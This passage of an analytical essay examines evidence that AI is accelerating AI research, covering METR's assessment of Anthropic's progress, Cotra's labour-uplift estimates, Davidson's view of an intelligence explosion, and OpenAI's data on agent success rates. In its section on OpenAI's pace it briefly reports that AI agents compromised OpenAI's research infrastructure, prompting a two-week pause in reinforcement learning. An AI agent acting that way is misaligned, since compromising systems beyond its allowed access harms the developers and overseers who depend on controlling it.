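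On the next suite, the horizon rose from 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5 to 17.4 hours for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, released about four and a half months later. This is 1.8 doublings, or one every 2.4 months. The table compares these rates, and METR's estimates for all developers, with AECI.

| Measure | Earlier rate | Later rate | Acceleration multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic | about 15 points a year | about 29 points a year | 1.9 |
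| Time horizon, Anthropic, later rate only to April 2026 | doubles every 3.8 months | doubles every 2.4 months | 1.6 |
| Time horizon, all developers, baseline from 2023 | doubles every 4.3 months | doubles every 3.6 months | 1.2 |
| Time horizon, all developers, baseline from 2024 | doubles every 2.9 months | doubles every 3.6 months | 0.8 |

The 1.6 for Anthropic is only weak support for the AECI result, because it depends on one model, Mythos Preview, whose horizon is near the ceiling of the task suite. The 95% interval for that horizon, 8.5 to 55 hours, is enough by itself to allow multipliers from 0.7 to 3. The change of tasks in METR's January update may also have inflated the multiplier. The update cut the horizon of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 by 57%. If it would have cut Claude 3 Opus's horizon by as much, the earlier doubling time would be about 3.1 months and the multiplier only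 1.3.

The trend to October 2026 gives less support to a large acceleration. If the horizon grew from Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours at Anthropic's earlier pace, it would reach about 39 hours by the end of October. At 1.9 times that pace, it would reach about 250 hours, longer than any task in METR's newest suite. METR's November trend, which has a doubling time of 3.6 months, also implies about 39 hours for that date.

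The published horizons don't show the doubling time shortening by anything like a factor of 1.9. This is weaker evidence against the AECI result than it sounds, partly because METR's November estimate is a single rate that wasn't designed to compare the periods before and after October 2025. Some models could also be well above the trend line.

The two measures also cover different models. Kinniment and colleagues tested public models from several developers, while the AECI estimate uses Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones. Mowshowitz thought one could argue from public models alone that there was a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change in the rate more plausible.

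The horizon data also include almost nothing from May to October, about half of the year in question. AECI has more data for those months, but METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated too.

Even with perfect data, the two scales might not match. As dprkay notes, a steady rise in AECI corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. At the earlier rates, one doubling corresponded to about five AECI points. If that ratio had held, 29 points a year would mean a doubling every two months, slightly faster than the fast end of METR's interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. But the ratio could change. Each doubling of human time could add more difficulty for AI on long tasks than on short ones, or the AECI scale could be stretched at the top.

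AECI is probably the better measure for Anthropic's threshold, because it covers Anthropic specifically and includes more of the relevant models. Still, the task horizons are a reason to doubt that the multiplier is as high as 1.9. The public evidence fits a multiplier of about 1.5 at least as well, and the case for a higher figure depends heavily on what Anthropic redacted.

### Was it AI?

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. With an overall multiplier of 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Lifland and colleagues used this figure in their forecasts.

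METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from training compute growing faster. It was much less certain about the remaining causes, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

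The timing could also have an ordinary explanation, which is that Anthropic got the full benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI. In November 2026, the forum user nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that progress on the public ECI had already doubled in speed around mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. That speed-up came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's rate of progress did not change in this way until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. If AI-assisted research had added to the gain from reasoning models, one might expect a company's rate of progress to have doubled twice, but each company's doubled only once.

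This is a good objection to treating the whole increase as AI-driven. It also affects the baseline, because Anthropic's slow period would then be a time before it adopted a method its main competitor was already using. METR accepts part of the objection. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but claims that AI has since become the main reason progress has stayed fast.

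If AECI has followed one straight line since October 2025, that claim holds only if the contribution from other causes shrank by about as much as AI's contribution grew, which would be a convenient coincidence. This could have happened, for instance if reinforcement learning gave a temporary boost that faded as research agents improved. Alternatively, the line may not be straight. When dprkay refitted METR's chart with a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards was about 1.6 times the earlier one. He or she suspected that the acceleration was nearer 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently.

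Another forum user, Grendel1209 (2026), argued in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that if AI were really doubling progress at Anthropic, OpenAI, whose models are not far behind, should see a similar effect. Grendel1209 added that OpenAI's internal data don't clearly show one.

Anthropic's second condition requires only that AI be a *plausible* cause, and METR's guess of 80% is enough to meet it. The first condition is harder to judge, because the central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold and the baseline may be too slow. Cotra, who did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Since the policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects, she may well be right even if the current multiplier is somewhat below 2.

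### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra argues that a twofold acceleration implies a much larger labour uplift. Her derivation has three steps, each with its own assumption.

The first step separates computing power from better algorithms. Cotra treats capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. Suppose progress used to be 2 units a year, one from compute and one from algorithms. Doubling it to 4 units requires 3 from algorithms, so they would have to improve three times as fast. If algorithms supplied two thirds of the original progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. This gives Cotra's range of about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because both the acceleration and AI's share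 of it are uncertain.

Next, Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In the standard economic formula she uses, called Cobb-Douglas, the speed of algorithmic progress is then proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute)

With experiment compute growing as before, doubling the speed takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, which gives the range of 4 to 9.

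The third step accounts for diminishing returns. When algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, a year of research uses up 2.5 years' worth of the easier ideas, while the company has hired only one year's worth of new staff. AI has to make up the difference, which grows each month that the faster pace continues. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about 10, and stresses that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

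Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside, with everything they do, including thinking and talking, ten times as fast. This is different from giving every researcher a team of ten assistants. A team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done, so a company probably couldn't get this much uplift by hiring.

The result is very sensitive to the first number. The table gives the results of the first two steps for three values of AI's effect on overall progress, assuming that algorithms originally supplied between half and two thirds of progress.

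| AI's effect on overall progress | Effect on algorithmic progress | Labour uplift before diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 |
| 1.7 times | 2.0 to 2.4 times | 4 to 6 |
| 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2 to 3 |

The assumption about experiments matters even more. In Kwa's model from early 2026, labour counts for much less than in Cotra's formula, so doubling the speed of software progress takes about a 26-fold uplift, and tripling it takes about a 175-fold uplift. Nobody thinks that Anthropic's researchers work 175 times as fast, so if AI did cause a twofold acceleration, labour must matter more than Kwa assumed. A sceptic could equally conclude that AI didn't cause most of the acceleration.

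There is little independent evidence on labour uplift to help decide between these readings. In October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's 10. They answered with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. Developers in METR's first trial had overestimated how much AI helped them, but by far too little to account for a reported factor of 12.

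In July, Kwa (2026) instead started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the code was as good and as concise as before, he found that the researcher uplift from coding agents was above 2 in every economic model he tried. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions. An uplift just above 2 would fit an overall acceleration of 1.3 much better than an acceleration of 2. However, Kwa's figure is a lower limit that covers only coding, and it dates from several months earlier.

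Some researchers had doubted even much smaller figures. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered what it would mean if AI helped Anthropic as much as if its technical staff worked four times as fast. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely at the time, and said he would radically shorten his timelines if he believed it. According to Mowshowitz, he expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

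### Shorter timelines and an intelligence explosion

Cotra warned that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks this combines two questions that need separate answers: how soon AI will fully automate AI research, and whether progress would then keep accelerating without more computing power, which he calls an intelligence explosion.

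On the first question, Davidson considers METR's assessment strong evidence for earlier dates, because AI is better at research and improving faster than he had realised. On the second, he updates only moderately, because continued acceleration depends on a feedback loop with three stages. More capable AI has to provide more research labour, more labour has to increase the total research effort, and more effort has to produce more capable AI.

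Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, since a moderate rise in ECI seems to have produced a large rise in labour. He is less sure about the second. Labour produced a twofold speed-up even though compute for experiments didn't grow any faster, so progress doesn't depend strictly on whichever input grows more slowly. But compute could still become a bottleneck later. Some new algorithms may also work only at larger scales, in which case researchers would have to wait for bigger training runs to find them.

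METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Davidson counts this finding as evidence against such bottlenecks. But the details of METR's bottleneck analysis are redacted, so outsiders can't tell how strong that evidence is.

The evidence slightly supports the third stage, even for someone who accepts that progress sped up but rejects METR's explanation. If AI supplied less of the extra labour than METR thinks, each unit of research effort must have produced more progress than expected, as happened with reinforcement learning. This reasoning doesn't hold if the acceleration is partly an artefact of the AECI scale.

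Davidson is less confident in an intelligence explosion than Lifland and colleagues are. Even without one, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster, which he thinks is already more than people can handle. METR has so far published only one multiplier for Anthropic, comparing one year with the years before it, and it is hard to tell from that whether the speed would settle at that level or keep rising. In an intelligence explosion, each new multiplier would be higher than the last.

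## Autumn 2026: success rates on real research tasks at OpenAI and Google

While METR was assessing Anthropic, OpenAI was measuring how well AI agents did the tasks its researchers gave them. It published *Research acceleration* (2026) on 6 September and a second study, whose title begins with the same words, on 18 November. The tasks are ordinary work at an AI company, so they are a good test of whether time horizons measured on benchmarks also apply to research.

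By October, agents working without help were finishing 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR's benchmark trend implies that by then they could complete 39-hour tasks half the time. The writer Ramez Naam concluded in November that benchmark horizons greatly overstate both what AI can do at work and how fast it is improving. He is probably right about what it can do, but the data are weak evidence about how fast it is improving.

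### How OpenAI judged the tasks

OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the tasks researchers had delegated and judge whether each had succeeded. It then grouped the tasks by estimates, rather than measurements, of how long they would take a person.

OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. The unclear cases probably include much of the open-ended work, so the results mostly describe tasks that are fairly easy to check.

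The November study used an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded more often when people helped. In the six months before the September study, researchers stepped in at least once on over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

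Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference (running a finished model). TechRadar's Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported the 25% success rate as a 75% failure rate. That overstates the failures, because the 75% includes any tasks that agents finished after a single correction.

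OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the higher success rates don't necessarily mean the agents improved. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on inference tasks. If monitoring grows from a fifth of these tasks to three fifths, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 57%. The September study did find that researchers were using agents much more for monitoring. But researchers might also give better agents harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement.

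### Agent use and research output

OpenAI's best-known figure from September is that its research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that this measures only how long the agents ran. Fortune's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), however, described it as more than three days of research output.

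eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts it to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day, including agents that run at the same time and agents that other agents start. Four agents running for 6.2 hours each would give the same total, whether they solved a problem or repeated one mistake all day. Nor does a long runtime imply a long time horizon.

Agent use was growing much faster than any measure of what agents can do. By October, OpenAI averaged 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The median researcher's daily use, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. Epoch AI's Emberson found a similar pace in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Part of the increase may come from researchers switching to more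 expensive models. Agent runtime grew 1.8-fold in about two months, but it doesn't measure research speed, and nobody claims that OpenAI's research became 1.8 times faster.

OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind these figures. As agents take over the easier work, the tasks they can't do take up more of researchers' time. Computing power also limits how many experiments people can run. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot. High-level planning still accounted for very little of what agents wrote.

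The November study's survey of 101 people comes closer to measuring labour uplift. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents. If 60% of a team with agents gets as much done as the whole team without them, the labour uplift is about 1.7. That would make software progress about 11% faster in Kwa's simple model and 29% faster in Cotra's formula. Such guesses may be unreliable, since developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged AI's effect on their work. Even so, 1.7 is far below the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in October.

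Anthropic also measures the share of its research that AI leads, meaning Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. In Kwa's model, if AI takes over 26% of the work and people still have to do the rest, software progress speeds up by less than 7%. A large change in how people work can therefore have a small effect on the pace of research.

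### How fast OpenAI's models are improving

OpenAI's November study includes an ECI series for its own models among its measures of research output. ECI tracks the pace of progress more directly than agent use does, and it shows no clear acceleration in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR sees no break in the trend of either ECI or MCI, another index it uses.

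Public scores also show a fairly steady pace since late 2024. Epoch AI found that the best models' ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for earlier models. OpenAI's scores rose by about 13 points a year between o3, which scored 147 in April 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 in September 2026. nostalgebraist likewise found that OpenAI's pace had been roughly constant since its jump in 2024.

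OpenAI's pretraining loss gives a very different answer. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using the loss, or the equivalent measure perplexity, to compare developers and set shared safety standards.

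*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) analysed figures OpenAI released for 13 models, all tested on data from OpenAI's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the new rate, models improve as much in about six months as they did in the previous three or four years.

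OpenAI would arguably have already reached the fivefold speed-up in its Critical threshold if it measured progress by pretraining loss, but its progress as measured by ECI has hardly sped up since 2024.

AI may not have caused the faster fall in loss. The forum user gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In gw's account, OpenAI then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research at once, and used computing power it previously couldn't use well. The 2026 rate would then look extraordinary partly because the earlier rate was unusually low.

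The November interviews fit this explanation for GPT-6 Astra, since the researchers credited the ideas they discussed to people. But the researchers said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, helped produce key pretraining insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. AI may therefore have contributed more to the end of the trend than to its sudden start.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That gain equals more than a year and a half of progress at the recent ECI pace, but measured by loss alone, OpenAI made almost no progress between the two models. Leaving out such gains makes the baseline look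 slower and the later acceleration larger.

On 5 December, METR suggested that the mismatch might also arise because models differ in how much they benefit from longer outputs, which include their reasoning. A new model might predict text much better than an old one but gain less from reasoning at length, so its benchmark scores would rise less than expected from its loss. Techkoll notes that this is only a hypothesis, from a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

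OpenAI's pace also depends on its safeguards. In July it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after agents compromised its research infrastructure. When it later restricted work on GPT-6 Astra, computing power for that class of models fell by 59% in a week, but researchers redirected about 85% of the freed computing power to other models. A measured slowdown could therefore reflect safeguards, even if AI was helping researchers as much as before.

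### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark horizons with the tasks agents complete at work. He used OpenAI's November data, along with figures on Google's internal tasks from its model card (a document describing a model and its test results) for Gemini 4 Argon.

Naam used a model's ECI score to estimate the 80% time horizon METR would measure for it, then divided that by the model's 80% horizon on the company's real tasks. The estimated benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. With the horizons in the AI 2027 scenario, the ratios were 111 for OpenAI and 114 for Google.

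Naam also estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. With those internal horizons, the benchmark horizons in the 33-fold and 41-fold comparisons would be a little over six hours.

OpenAI's October success rates allow a rough check of Naam's 12-minute figure. A logistic curve like METR's, drawn through 46% success at 2.8 hours and 35% at 5.7 hours (the middle lengths of the two groups of tasks), reaches 80% success at about 16 minutes. Naam's figure is therefore reasonable for OpenAI's data, even though the same agents finish a third of day-long tasks.

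The 26.7-hour figure is harder to believe. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview in April, so reaching 26.7 hours by September would take a doubling every 1.6 months. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would have reached about 8 hours, or 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. That gap is still very large, but it is much closer to Naam's lower ratios.

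### Is the gap in hours real?

In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections, one of which is that ECI may not be the right measure. This matters for the 26.7-hour estimate, which depends heavily on how one converts a score into hours. The general finding is less affected, because METR's own measurements and trend also give horizons far longer than 12 minutes.

Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company has published much less, which he criticises, so another objection is that Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's public models don't lead by enough to explain the gap. Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164. On software engineering, Claude leads by 167 to 164. At 14 points a year, that three-point lead is less than three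 months of progress. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, which would take a year and a half at 3.6 months each. An unreleased Anthropic model could be further ahead.

The third objection, that some real tasks are impossible, seems stronger. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a problem that has no fix, or to test an idea without access to the necessary data. METR checks its benchmark tasks for faults like these. If 10% of real tasks are impossible, an agent must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Given the slope of the October curve, the 80% horizon would then be about a third as long as if every task were possible.

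The estimated human times could explain even more of the gap. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's code, adjusting for the 5-to-18-fold difference in time between METR's contractors and maintainers would shrink the gap from 33-fold to about two- to seven-fold. Counting only the tasks agents finish without help may also understate what they can do, since a researcher might step in to save time when the agent would have finished anyway.

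The 33-fold figure shows that a benchmark horizon is a poor guide to how long a task a research team can hand over, not that agents are 33 times less capable than benchmarks suggest. At 50% reliability, OpenAI's October curve gives a horizon of about 2.2 hours, while METR's trend implies 39 hours. Greenblatt had estimated that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. A safety commitment based on a level test therefore has to specify whether it means hours on benchmarks or hours on the company's own work, because the two could reach the same threshold more than a year apart.

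### Is the gap growing?

Naam argues that the gap widens every month, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends would imply. If he is right, the benchmark doubling time is too short for real research, which would be a more serious problem for a rate test than a constant gap.

But OpenAI's success rates are compatible with very different growth rates. The table gives horizons from logistic curves drawn through the two success rates for March and the two for October. The curves have a separate slope for each month in the first two rows, as METR's do for each model, and the same slope for both months in the last two.

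| Slope of the curves | Reliability | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 50% | 51 min | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Separate | 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |
| Shared | 50% | 37 min | 2.5 hours | 3.5 months |
| Shared | 80% | 7 min | 28 min | 3.5 months |

The 19-month figure supports Naam, but it is sensitive to small changes in the data. The 80% horizon is far shorter than the two-hour tasks used to draw the curve, so it depends heavily on the curve's slope. If agents had done worse in October, finishing 30% of four-to-eight-hour tasks instead of 35%, the separate October curve would have been steeper and its 80% horizon would have been longer, at 36 minutes instead of 16.

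Barry had found that a shared slope predicted METR's data best. With a shared slope, each doubling of task length in OpenAI's data divides the odds of success by about 1.8, almost the same as on METR's tasks. The resulting doubling time is 3.5 months, close to METR's 3.6. The close match may be luck, because there are only four success rates and the tasks researchers delegated changed. Still, the data give no good reason to think that horizons are growing much more slowly on real tasks than on METR's.

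Impossible tasks could also make the gap appear to grow. If one task in five is impossible, no agent can reach 80% success on real tasks of any length, so the 80% horizon stays at zero even as agents improve and the benchmark horizon rises. A smaller share of impossible tasks has a weaker effect, but it still lowers the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon.

A horizon can also be wrong by a large factor while its growth rate is about right, as ErnestScribbler found for errors in human times. Kinniment and colleagues found similar doubling times on cheap and costly tasks, which is consistent with this. OpenAI could test this on its own work by having its newest agents redo a fixed sample of the tasks that researchers delegated in March. The comparison would no longer depend on what researchers choose to delegate, and the same impossible tasks would lower the success rates of both generations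 of agents.
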